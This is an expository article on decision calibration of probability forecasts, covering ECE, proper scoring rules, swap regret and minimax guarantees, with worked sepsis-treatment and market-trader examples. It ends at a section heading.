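# Decision calibration as a standard for the probability forecasts AI systems give to people

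## Probability forecasts, calibration and scoring

A probability forecast is a stated probability that an event will happen, given to someone who must act before learning the outcome. Computer models produce these forecasts for hospital patients, school pupils who may drop out and tomorrow's weather, and a language model will give one in answer to almost any question. People who rely on these forecasts need some test of their quality, but there are several, and a forecaster can pass one and fail another.

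A hospital model might use a patient's chart to estimate the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. A doctor sees this probability and must decide whether to treat. Waiting is dangerous, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites a 4 percent rise in mortality with each hour of delay. But treating everyone is also a poor choice, because treatment has its own drawbacks and most patients do not have sepsis. The doctor, or an auditor with access to the hospital's records, therefore needs a test for judging the model's probabilities.

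Many hospitals already use a similar model. The health-records company Epic sells a sepsis model that scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a ranking of risk and not an absolute probability, although it looks like a percentage. In that paper's data from three hospitals around Boston, 14.5 percent of the hospitalizations flagged at a threshold of 25 involved sepsis. The model in the example below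 is simpler than Epic's. It gives each patient one number, which its makers intend as a probability.

### Why one forecast cannot be checked alone

Suppose the model gives Alice a 0.3 probability of sepsis and she turns out to have it. That does not show the forecast was wrong, because 0.3 is a substantial chance. The hospital cannot repeat Alice's night a thousand times to count how often she has sepsis. It also cannot count cases among identical patients, because no two patients share exactly the same history and sequence of vital signs, as Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) point out in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*.

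The frequency of sepsis among patients like Alice depends on which similarities we use to group them. In the Boston data, sepsis occurred in 7.0 percent of hospitalizations of patients over 69 and in 2.9 percent of hospitalizations of women. If Alice is 75, she belongs to both groups. We could narrow the group to women over 69 with her laboratory results, but if we keep adding characteristics, Alice will eventually be the only patient left, and the frequency will be either 0 or 1.

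Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces it to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach and applies it to algorithmic risk scores. However, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) ties each prediction to a particular abstraction of the case and concludes that there is no real problem to solve. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view the records contain outcomes but no individual probabilities.

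*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that we can learn the average outcome in a large enough group from data, but not an individual's probability. Collina and colleagues build on this by asking which properties would make true probabilities useful, then testing forecasts for those properties group by group.

Whether a forecaster passes therefore depends on the choice of groups. Hu observes that only a perfect forecaster can pass on every group, because one can always form a group from the patients that an imperfect forecaster got wrong. The tests that follow differ mainly in how they group patients before taking averages.

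### Calibration

The oldest way to sort cases is by the forecast itself. For example, we can group all the patients who received a forecast of 0.3 and check whether about 30 percent of them had sepsis. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gave the definition that later work cites: a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30 percent occur, and likewise for other values. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, calibration requires the average of y among cases with forecast p to equal p, for every p in use.

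Dawid liked the criterion partly because it does not require a "true" probability of rain on a given day, a notion he doubted anyone could make precise. His theory also lets the examiner choose other test sets of days, using any information available before the outcome. The examiner may not choose days by their outcomes, because selecting only the dry days could make any forecaster look bad.

Forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, so an auditor needs to measure how far off they are. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between each forecast value and how often the event happened in the cases given that value, weighted by the value's share of all cases. Here is a hypothetical record of 100 patients on a high-risk ward.

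| Forecast | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08. On average the forecast misses the frequency by eight percentage points. The direction of the miss drops out of the calculation: the model runs too low at 0.1 and 0.5 and too high at 0.3 and 0.8. (The table treats the observed frequencies as exact. With a real sample this small they would not be, and estimating ECE well is harder than the arithmetic suggests.)

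Calibration does not single out one correct forecast for a given case. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent and another at 30 percent without contradiction. Each has grouped tomorrow with a different collection of days, and each may be right about how often it rains on those days. The reference class problem therefore remains, because the forecaster chooses the class.

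### Scoring rules

A different approach uses a scoring rule to score each forecast against its outcome, then averages the scores. Lower scores are better here. The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)² between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. If Alice has sepsis after a forecast of 0.1, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log score is 2.30. If the forecast was 0.001, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.91. If the forecast was zero, the log score is infinite.

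Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

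The average Brier score also splits into parts, and the split shows what calibration leaves out:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance.

Calibration error here is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table. Resolution is the weighted average squared distance between each row's frequency and the base rate, the overall share of patients with sepsis. It is large when the forecasts separate patients who are likely to be ill from patients who are not. Outcome variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. In this example, 36 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the variance is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304. The calibration error is 0.007 and the resolution is 0.0574, so the Brier score is 0.007 − 0.0574 + 0.2304 = 0.180. Foster and Hart (*Proper Calibeating*, 2026) trace this decomposition to work by Sanders, Murphy, and DeGroot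 and Fienberg between 1963 and 1983. They combine resolution and variance into a single term, refinement, and show that the same kind of decomposition holds for every proper scoring rule.

A model that instead gives every patient a probability of 0.36 has only one row, with a frequency of 0.36, so its calibration error and ECE are both zero. It is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the doctor identify who is ill. Dawid noted that a weather forecaster who always announced the long-run frequency of rain would likewise be calibrated without being good. The Brier score does distinguish the two models. The base-rate model has no resolution and scores 0.2304, which is worse than the original model's 0.180. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) describes a common distinction in which calibration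 stands for the trustworthiness of predictions and accuracy for their usefulness.

### What the doctor does with the number

How useful a forecast is depends on the decision it informs. A decision task is a set of actions together with a utility for each pair of action and outcome. The doctor can either treat the patient or not. Treating has a utility of −4 whether or not the patient has sepsis. Not treating has a utility of −10 if the patient has sepsis and 0 otherwise.

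The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected utility if the forecast is taken as the true probability. At forecast p, leaving the patient untreated has an expected loss of 10p and treating has a loss of 4, so the doctor treats when p is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, either action is a best response. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) derives such thresholds from the relative losses from the two possible mistakes. A false alarm adds a loss of 4. A missed case adds 6, because the loss is 10 when treatment would have kept it to 4. The ratio of 4 to 6 is the same as the ratio of the threshold, 0.4, to its complement, 0.6.

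With these costs, a doctor who follows the model treats the 40 patients in the lower two rows of the table, at a cost of 160, and leaves 60 untreated, of whom 10 have sepsis, at a cost of 100. The total is 260. A doctor who follows the base-rate forecaster sees 0.36 for every patient, treats nobody, and misses 36 cases, at a cost of 360. Treating everyone would cost 400. The doctor's total cost is therefore 100 higher with the base-rate forecaster, which is perfectly calibrated, than with the model, which has an ECE of 0.08.

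Calibration is still useful to the doctor. Gopalan and Hu prove for every decision task that, if the forecasts are calibrated, someone who knows nothing about the patient beyond the forecast can do no better than to best respond to it. Calibration makes it safe to take the number at face value, though the number may still be uninformative.

The doctor's losses also define a scoring rule, which scores each forecast by the loss from acting on it: 4 if the forecast is above 0.4, and otherwise 10 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not. This rule is proper because, if the true probability is q, reporting q leads to the action with the lowest expected loss, so reporting another number cannot lower it. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives this argument for virtually any decision problem. Conversely, for any proper scoring rule, Foster and Hart construct a decision task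 that induces it, in which the action is to choose a number to report. For bounded scores and utilities, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, treat decision tasks and proper scoring rules as interchangeable and write a decision-maker's payoff as a proper score.

The doctor's rule, though, gives 0.5 and 0.8 the same score because both lead to treatment. Suppose an engineer corrects the model so that its four forecasts match the true frequencies of 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.70. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.180 to 0.173. The doctor's total loss stays at 260 because no forecast has crossed the treatment threshold of 0.4.

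The Brier and log scores are averages over many such users. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that the Brier score equals the expected loss when the costs of the two mistakes vary so that every treatment threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the log score instead weights each threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. An auditor who reports a Brier score is in effect assuming that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is true of doctors in few hospitals.

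An auditor who knows the users can build the test around their actions. In Wisconsin's public schools, a Dropout Early Warning System predicts each pupil's chance of graduating on time, and the authorities sort the predictions into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The category determines what help a pupil gets, so it makes sense to compare the average prediction within each category with the graduation rate there, and according to Derr and colleagues the two do not match.

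Decision calibration makes that kind of check the standard. A forecaster is decision calibrated for a user if, for each action, the average forecast in the cases where its forecasts lead the user to take that action matches how often the event happened. The original model is decision calibrated for this doctor, despite its ECE. The 40 patients it leads the doctor to treat have an average forecast of 0.65, and 26 of them (65%) have sepsis. The other 60 have an average forecast of one in six, and 10 of them (one in six) have sepsis. The model is not decision calibrated for a doctor with a threshold of 0.2, who would leave only the patients in the first row untreated, because its forecasts for those patients are too low.

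Whether an auditor should adopt this standard depends on whether it can be checked from the records a hospital keeps and whether it protects the doctor from a forecaster that picks its numbers to steer the doctor's actions.

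## What decision calibration requires and what it guarantees

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration using the example of a company that sells one model to many healthcare providers. The model takes an image of a skin lesion and returns a probability for each of several diseases. The providers have different treatments available and weigh mistakes differently, and the company trained the model without knowing how each provider weighs them. A provider wants to know whether acting on the probabilities is a good policy given how it weighs mistakes, and how large its losses will be.

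### Predicted loss and actual loss

A decision rule turns a forecast into an action, for example "treat if the forecast is above 0.4". A doctor can calculate the rule's average loss in two ways. The doctor can assume the model's probabilities are correct, use them to calculate each patient's expected loss, and average the results, which requires no outcome data. Or the doctor can wait for the real outcomes and average the actual losses.

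Zhao and colleagues call a forecaster decision calibrated, for a class of loss functions and a class of decision rules, if the two averages agree for every pairing of a loss function with a rule. Write p for the forecast, δ for the rule, and ℓ(y, a) for the loss from action a when the outcome is y. (A loss is a utility with its sign reversed.) The condition is

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p))],

where y is the real outcome and ŷ is an imaginary one that equals 1 with probability p. Usually the rules of interest are the best responses for the losses in the class, so it is enough to name the losses. The company can then advertise the class, and each provider can check whether its own losses belong to it.

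Suppose a sepsis model sorts 400 patients into four equal groups.

| Forecast | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |

Each forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. The doctor from the earlier example loses 4 for each patient treated and 10 for each untreated patient who has sepsis, and therefore treats when the forecast is above 0.4. If the forecasts were correct, 10 + 30 = 40 of the 200 untreated patients would have sepsis, for a loss of 400, and treating the other 200 would add 800, for a predicted loss of 1,200. In fact 20 + 20 = 40 of the untreated patients had sepsis, so the model's errors at 0.1 and 0.3 cancel and the actual loss is also 1,200.

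### Zero average error for each action

However, agreement on one doctor's total loss is a weak test. This doctor's loss from treating a patient is 4 whether or not the patient has sepsis, so the comparison doesn't test the accuracy of the forecasts for treated patients. If only 40 of the 200 treated patients had sepsis instead of 140, the predicted and actual losses would both still be 1,200. But the doctor would have lost 800 by treating patients whose total loss would have been only 400 if left untreated. The definition rules out such forecasts if the class also contains losses that depend on the outcomes of treated patients, because it requires predicted and actual losses to match for every pairing of a rule with a loss.

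A little algebra turns the definition into something simpler. With a yes-or-no outcome, we can write any loss as

ℓ(y, a) = ℓ(0, a) + y·s(a), where s(a) = ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a).

The slope s(a) is the extra loss from action a when the event happens. For the doctor it is 10 for leaving a patient untreated and 0 for treating. If we subtract the actual loss from the predicted loss, the terms ℓ(0, a) cancel and leave

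predicted loss − actual loss = Σ s(a) × (share of cases assigned to a) × (average forecast − frequency among those cases),

with the sum running over the actions. If the average error is zero for every action, the predicted loss equals the actual loss whatever the slopes are. For the converse, choose a loss whose slope is 1 for one action and 0 for all the others. The sum then reduces to the average error for that action, weighted by its share of cases, so the two losses agree only if the error is zero. For a class that contains all losses over a given set of actions, the original definition is therefore the same as the one given earlier, zero average error for each action. Zhao and colleagues prove the general version, for any number of possible outcomes, by showing that the largest gap between predicted and actual loss, over losses of a fixed size, equals the sum across actions of the sizes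 of the average errors.

Later authors often start from the simpler form. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, take it from Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, and call it a slight strengthening of the original. It is stronger for a single user, as the example of the treated patients showed. The four-group model satisfies the simpler form for this doctor because the average forecast equals the frequency among both the untreated patients (0.2) and the treated patients (0.7).

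### No swap of actions would have helped

Swap regret is the most a decision-maker could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, chosen separately for each action. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, write it as

max over σ of E[U(σ(r(p)), y) − U(r(p), y)],

where U is the utility, r(p) is the action taken at forecast p, and σ assigns a replacement to each action. A user who best responds to decision calibrated forecasts has no swap regret. The proof takes one action at a time.

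1. Take all the cases in which action a was the best response, and let m be their average forecast. By decision calibration, m is also the frequency of the event among them.
2. Let b be any other action. At each forecast p in these cases, a had an expected loss no higher than b's, because a was the best response.
3. The expected loss of an action at forecast p is ℓ(0, a) + p·s(a), which is a straight line in p. Its average over the cases is therefore its value at the average forecast m. So at probability m, a still has an expected loss no higher than b's.
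4. Since m is also the frequency, the expected loss of a at m is the average loss the user really suffered, and the expected loss of b at m is what b would have cost in the same cases. Replacing a with b would not have helped.

The doctor's total loss from leaving 200 patients untreated was 400, and treating them would have raised it to 800. The loss from treating the other 200 was 800, and leaving them untreated would have raised it to 1,400. Collina and colleagues make the argument by comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which the forecasts are true. Antibiotics are the best choice for the treated patients in the imaginary world, and each action has the same average utility for them in both worlds, so antibiotics are also the best choice in the real one.

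The original paper states a slightly different guarantee, which compares a user's own best response with the best responses of other users in the class. Suppose one doctor treats patients when the forecast probability is above 0.4, and a colleague treats them when it is above 0.25. If the forecaster is decision calibrated for a class containing both doctors' losses, the first doctor would not have had a lower loss by using the colleague's threshold. This is because the first doctor's actual loss equals the predicted loss under either rule, and the predicted loss is no higher under the doctor's own rule than under the colleague's.

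### The user knows the loss in advance

The second guarantee follows from the formula for predicted minus actual loss. When every action's average error is zero, the difference is zero, so the doctor could have calculated the loss of 1,200 from the forecasts alone. Zhao and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because outcomes often arrive late or never, and a hospital may be unable to follow up all its patients. A hospital that knows its losses in advance can budget for them or decide not to use the model. The guarantee extends to new patients only to the extent that they resemble the patients on whom the forecaster passed the test. Ordinary models may not provide it. For an ordinary skin-lesion classifier in the same paper, actual losses were generally much greater than predicted ones.

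These guarantees hold for particular users. In the next table, three doctors use the four-group model. Each assigns a loss of 10 to leaving a patient with sepsis untreated, but they assign different losses to treatment. Each pair of numbers gives the average forecast and then the frequency.

| Threshold | Cost of treating | Untreated patients | Treated patients | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Saved by the best swap |
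|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.57, 0.53 | 550 | 650 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.57, 0.53 | 850 | 950 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.70 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the patients with a forecast of 0.3 are now treated, and the errors no longer cancel. The model fails the test for this doctor, whose losses are 100 higher than the forecasts implied. Yet no swap of actions would have helped, since the untreated patients had a frequency of 0.2 and were rightly left untreated. The doctor with a threshold of 0.15 has the same biased groups but would have gained from a swap, because at that threshold patients with a frequency of 0.2 should be treated. In *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, Roth and Shi (2024) accordingly describe lack of bias for each action as a sufficient condition for low swap regret. An auditor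 who finds a bias has shown that the guarantee does not apply, but must still calculate whether the bias harmed the user.

### Older standards as special cases

A forecast with more than two possible outcomes, such as several skin diseases, is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Calibration can mean several things for such a forecast, and Zhao and colleagues show that three established meanings are each equivalent to decision calibration for some class of users.

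| Standard | What it requires | Users it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Among cases whose most likely class has probability β, that class is correct in a share β | Those who name a class or answer "don't know", losing 0 if right, 1 if wrong, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for "don't know" |
| Classwise calibration | For each class, among cases that give it probability β, it occurs in a share β | Those who answer yes, no or "don't know" about one class, with separate costs for a wrong yes and a wrong no |
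| Distribution calibration | Among cases with the same full list of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions | Everyone, with any set of actions and any losses |

The proof for confidence calibration turns a condition on actions into a condition on individual forecast values. A user who loses β by answering "don't know" should name the most likely class when its probability is above 1 − β. This cut-off varies with β, so the forecaster must be unbiased among the cases above every possible cut-off. Two neighboring cut-offs differ only in the cases between them, so the forecaster must also be unbiased at every single level. Similarly, the doctors in the previous table with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.4 disagree only about the patients with a forecast of 0.3, so a forecaster that was unbiased for both doctors would have to be unbiased for those patients too.

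The table also makes it easier to see which users confidence calibration, an older standard, leaves out. Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 0.6 probability of being a harmless mole and a 0.4 probability of being melanoma. Confidence calibration checks only the 0.6, but a dermatologist who would remove the lesion once the risk of melanoma reaches 0.2 relies on the 0.4. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) argue more generally, in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, that neither confidence nor classwise calibration ensures good calibration when people use the predictions for later tasks.

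Distribution calibration covers the dermatologist and everyone else, but the number of distinct lists of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of classes, and so can the data needed to check them. Zhao and colleagues compromise by covering all users who choose among a limited number of actions, for which the data requirement grows only polynomially. Most hospitals choose among a few treatments, so this limit sacrifices little of practical value.

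### Regret over actions and regret over forecasts

The no-swap guarantee can still leave a user doing worse than the forecasts allow. Suppose the doctor with a threshold of 0.4 has another model, with these results:

| Forecast | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Frequency | Cost if untreated | Cost if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 450 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 50 | 400 |

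Both forecasts are below the threshold, so the doctor treats nobody. The average forecast and the frequency are both 0.25, so the forecaster is decision calibrated for this doctor. Both guarantees hold. The predicted and actual losses are both 500, and treating everyone instead would raise the loss to 800. But treating only the patients with a forecast of 0.2 would have reduced the loss by 50. They are the sicker group, even though the model gave them the lower forecast.

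Foster and Hart distinguish two kinds of regret. Swap regret compares the user's actions with rules that replace one action by another. Since the doctor took the same action in both groups, such a rule would have the doctor treat both groups or neither. Their own, stronger notion of regret compares the user's actions with every rule that maps forecasts to actions, including one that has the doctor treat patients at a forecast of 0.2 but not at 0.3. In one of their illustrations, the user's action changes at a forecast of 0.5, and swap regret is zero even though the event happened only 20 percent of the time when the forecast was 0.7.

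Foster and Hart prove that the stronger regret equals the calibration error measured by the scoring rule that the user's utilities induce. For the doctor, that error is the loss from acting on the forecast minus the loss from acting on the true frequency. It is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 per patient in the first group and zero in the second. The average is 0.25 per patient, which over 200 patients adds up to the loss of 50 that the doctor could have avoided.

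Another result in the longer version of *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* helps explain where the doctor's 50 went. Replacing each of a decision calibrated forecaster's forecasts with the average of all its forecasts that lead to the same action produces a fully calibrated forecaster. The new forecaster has at most one value per action and leads the user to the same actions as before, so following the original forecasts is exactly as good as following the averages. It issues 0.2 and 0.7 in the four-group example, and 0.25 for everyone in the two-group example. Decision calibration guarantees nothing about the distinctions that the averaging removes, such as the difference between 0.2 and 0.3. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) similarly describes the best-response action as a coarsening of the prediction.

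Full calibration protects the user from both kinds of regret because no other rule based on the forecast alone can then beat the best response, as Gopalan and Hu proved. Foster and Hart also prove the converse, so a procedure is calibrated if and only if no user with bounded utilities has any of the stronger regret. Bairaktari and colleagues state a similar equivalence for swap regret across all decision tasks. The two results agree because some tasks have a separate action for every forecast. If the task is to report a number and the penalty is the squared error, the best response is to report the forecast, so replacing actions is the same as replacing forecasts. The two kinds of regret can differ only for users who have fewer actions than the model has forecast values, as almost every doctor does.

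An auditor who worries about the gap can also use ECE. Collina and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between 0 and 1, best responding falls short of any other rule based on the forecast by at most twice the ECE. This bound can be very loose. In the two-group example, the ECE is 0.25, so the bound is 0.5, but the doctor's regret on the 0-to-1 scale is only 0.025.

### Best response as the safest rule

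Kiyani and colleagues prove that, under decision calibration, best responding is minimax optimal among all rules that map forecasts to actions. This at first seems to contradict the two-group example, but minimax optimal means that a rule has the best worst case. The user knows the forecasts and that the forecaster is decision calibrated, but does not know how often the event happens at each forecast value. Many sets of frequencies are consistent with that knowledge, and the user judges each rule by how it would do under the set least favorable to it.

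In the two-group example, decision calibration tells the doctor only that the two frequencies average 0.25. They could be 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.2 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.5. The doctor has four possible rules, with these average losses per patient:

| Rule | If the frequencies are 0.45 and 0.05 | If the forecasts are true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody (best response) | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
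| Treat only at 0.2 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| Treat only at 0.3 | 4.25 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Treat everyone | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Treating only at 0.2 is the best rule for the actual frequencies, but a doctor who adopted it without knowing them would risk an average loss of 4.50 to save 0.25.

The general proof follows the pattern of the table. The best response has the same expected loss under every consistent set of frequencies, because that loss depends only on the average frequency for each action, which decision calibration fixes. The forecasts themselves are one such set, and if they are the true frequencies, no rule can beat the best response. So any other rule's worst-case expected loss is at least as high as the best response's.

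So the theorem and the counterexample concern people with different information. Foster and Hart's regret measures what the doctor could have gained by knowing the frequency at each forecast value, which they note can only be computed after the fact. The theorem covers a doctor who has to act without that knowledge. Kiyani and colleagues make the same distinction, observing that a better rule based on the forecasts may exist even when there is no swap regret. An auditor with enough records to estimate the frequencies at 0.2 and 0.3 separately should not settle for their average, because those records would show that the doctor ought to treat the patients forecast at 0.2.

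The theorem also shows what a user gains from decision calibration over a weaker standard. If the doctor in the four-group example knows only that the model's forecasts are right on average across all patients, the minimax rule ignores the individual forecasts and treats everyone based on the overall average of 0.45, for a loss of 4 per patient. With decision calibration, the doctor can safely follow the forecasts, and the loss falls to 3. If the forecasts pass further calibration tests, the doctor still has no reason to stop best responding. If the average errors are small but not zero, best responding is close to minimax optimal, with a shortfall proportional to the size of the errors and the number of actions.

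The minimax rule yields lower utility than best responding when the worst case does not occur. Kiyani and colleagues compared the two on bike-rental data, using a model that met only a weaker calibration condition. On ordinary test data, the average utility was 0.474 for best responding and 0.463 for the minimax rule. When the researchers changed the outcomes to hurt best responding as much as the calibration condition allowed, its average utility fell to 0.393, compared with 0.412 for the minimax rule.

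### Limits of the guarantees

These guarantees all concern averages over a population. Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as one that the model's provider gives to the hospital, and caution that the hospital cannot pass it on to each patient. The guarantee may also fail for a recognizable part of the population. If the forecasts are too low for older untreated patients and too high for younger ones, the errors can cancel in the hospital's total while the older patients go without treatment they need. The definition also assumes that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. If a doctor considers antibiotics riskier for patients with kidney disease, her losses also depend on the patient's chart. Covering that doctor would require extending the standard to subgroups, much as multicalibration requires calibration within each of a chosen list of overlapping groups.

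Decision calibration also does not make a forecaster accurate. A model that gives every patient the base rate passes for every possible user. Zhao and colleagues therefore also track squared error, and an auditor comparing two models that both pass should compare their errors too, preferably measured by the user's own losses.

Finally, the no-swap proof assumes that the user's action does not affect the outcome. Step 4 evaluates the alternative action using the outcomes the patients actually had. That makes sense for a weather forecast, because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains, but antibiotics may prevent sepsis. Suppose 140 of the 200 treated patients would have developed sepsis without treatment, and treatment prevented half of those cases. The records would then contain 70 cases, a frequency of 0.35, against an average forecast of 0.7. An auditor would conclude that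 the forecasts were twice as high as they should have been and that the doctor should not have treated these patients, even though 70 more of them would have developed sepsis without treatment.

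## Swap regret and the choice of whose decisions to cover

A forecaster can be decision calibrated for one doctor and not for another, so anyone who adopts the standard has to decide whose decisions it should cover. A developer could list its users or try to protect everyone who might read the forecasts. To compare these options, we need to understand regret, which measures how much a user could have gained by following a different rule, and how fast a forecaster can reduce it.

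### Swap regret and external regret

A market trader might read a rain forecast each morning and then decide where to trade. This decision doesn't affect the weather.

| Where she trades | Loss if dry | Loss if it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Open stall | 0 | 10 |
| Stall with an awning | 1 | 5 |
| Indoor hall | 3 | 3 |

Her best response is the open stall when the chance of rain is below one in six, the awning when it is between one in six and one half, and the hall when it is above one half. Suppose the forecast is 0.25 on 50 days that all turn out dry and 0.75 on another 50 days that all turn out wet.

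| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Her choice | Her loss | Loss in the open | Loss under the awning | Loss in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 0 | Awning | 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 50 | Hall | 150 | 500 | 250 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | | 200 | 500 | 300 | 300 |

External regret compares the trader's loss with what she would have lost by doing the same thing every day. The best fixed choice would have lost her 300, and she lost only 200, so she has no external regret. But her swap regret is 50, because she would have saved that much by using the open stall on every day she put up the awning.

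In symbols, if a is her action on a given day, y the outcome and U her utility, her average external regret is

max over b of E[U(b, y) − U(a, y)],

where b is one fixed action. The earlier formula for swap regret has σ(a) in place of b. Swap regret is never the smaller of the two, because a rule σ may replace every action with the same b. For a user with only two actions, it is also at most twice the external regret (counting negative regret as zero), because there are only two possible replacements. So a user can have swap regret without external regret only if there are at least three actions, as there are for the trader.

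Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, give another reason to prefer the stricter measure. They cite research showing that low swap regret limits how much an opponent can extract from a decision-maker, even one who knows the decision-maker's algorithm.

### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

The link between calibration and regret comes from game theory. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) studied two players who play a game repeatedly. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's next move and plays the best response to that forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that the frequencies of the different combinations of moves approach correlated equilibria in the long run.

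A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of players' actions. A referee could draw a combination from the distribution and tell each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player could then expect to gain by disobeying, provided the others obey. A traffic light works this way. A driver who sees green can infer that the crossing traffic has red, so going is the best choice, and a driver who sees red has good reason to stop.

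If the referee draws its recommendations from the record of past play, a player told to do a cannot gain by doing b exactly when she would not have gained by replacing a with b throughout the record. Players who best respond to calibrated forecasts have no swap regret, so this condition holds for each of them. Having no external regret would not be enough, since the trader would do better to trade in the open when the referee told her to put up the awning.

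The players in this result need calibrated forecasts of opponents who are adapting to them. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster that randomizes can achieve calibration on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Without randomizing, the forecaster fails against an adversary who makes it rain whenever the forecast is 0.5 or lower and keeps it dry otherwise, because every forecast then differs by at least 0.5 from the frequency of rain on the days it is given. If the forecaster draws its forecast at random, the adversary may know the probability of each forecast but must choose the weather without seeing the draw.

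Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995 and later wrote it up in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022). If the number of days T is fixed and forecasts must be multiples of 1/m, the contest is a finite game in which the forecaster tries to minimize calibration error and the adversary tries to maximize it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a forecaster that randomizes can guarantee an expected error as low as if the adversary had to announce its strategy first.

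If the adversary did announce its strategy, forecasting would be easy. Each day the forecaster would calculate the chance of rain from the strategy and the history, then round it to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2m). Random variation adds about √(m/T), since a typical forecast value is used on T/m of the T days and the frequency over n days typically differs from the probability by about 1/√n. If m is about T^(1/3), both errors are of order T^(−1/3), which shrinks to zero as T grows. *Calibeating* (2022) describes this as the simplest proof, but notes that it shows a procedure exists without constructing one. Other researchers have since constructed efficient procedures.

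These procedures use only past forecasts and outcomes, so they require no knowledge of meteorology or medicine. A forecaster can also pass by always giving the base rate, but an auditor would spot that at once. A forecaster built on Foster and Vohra's result can give different numbers on different days, so its forecasts may look informed. An auditor should treat a pass as evidence that the numbers are safe to act on, and use other evidence to judge whether the forecaster knows its subject.

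The published version of *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent, and another always says 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the trader would lose twice as much by relying on the second.

The procedures adjust after each outcome, before making the next forecast, so their guarantee does not extend to an AI model that stops learning after training.

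### Covering a list of known users

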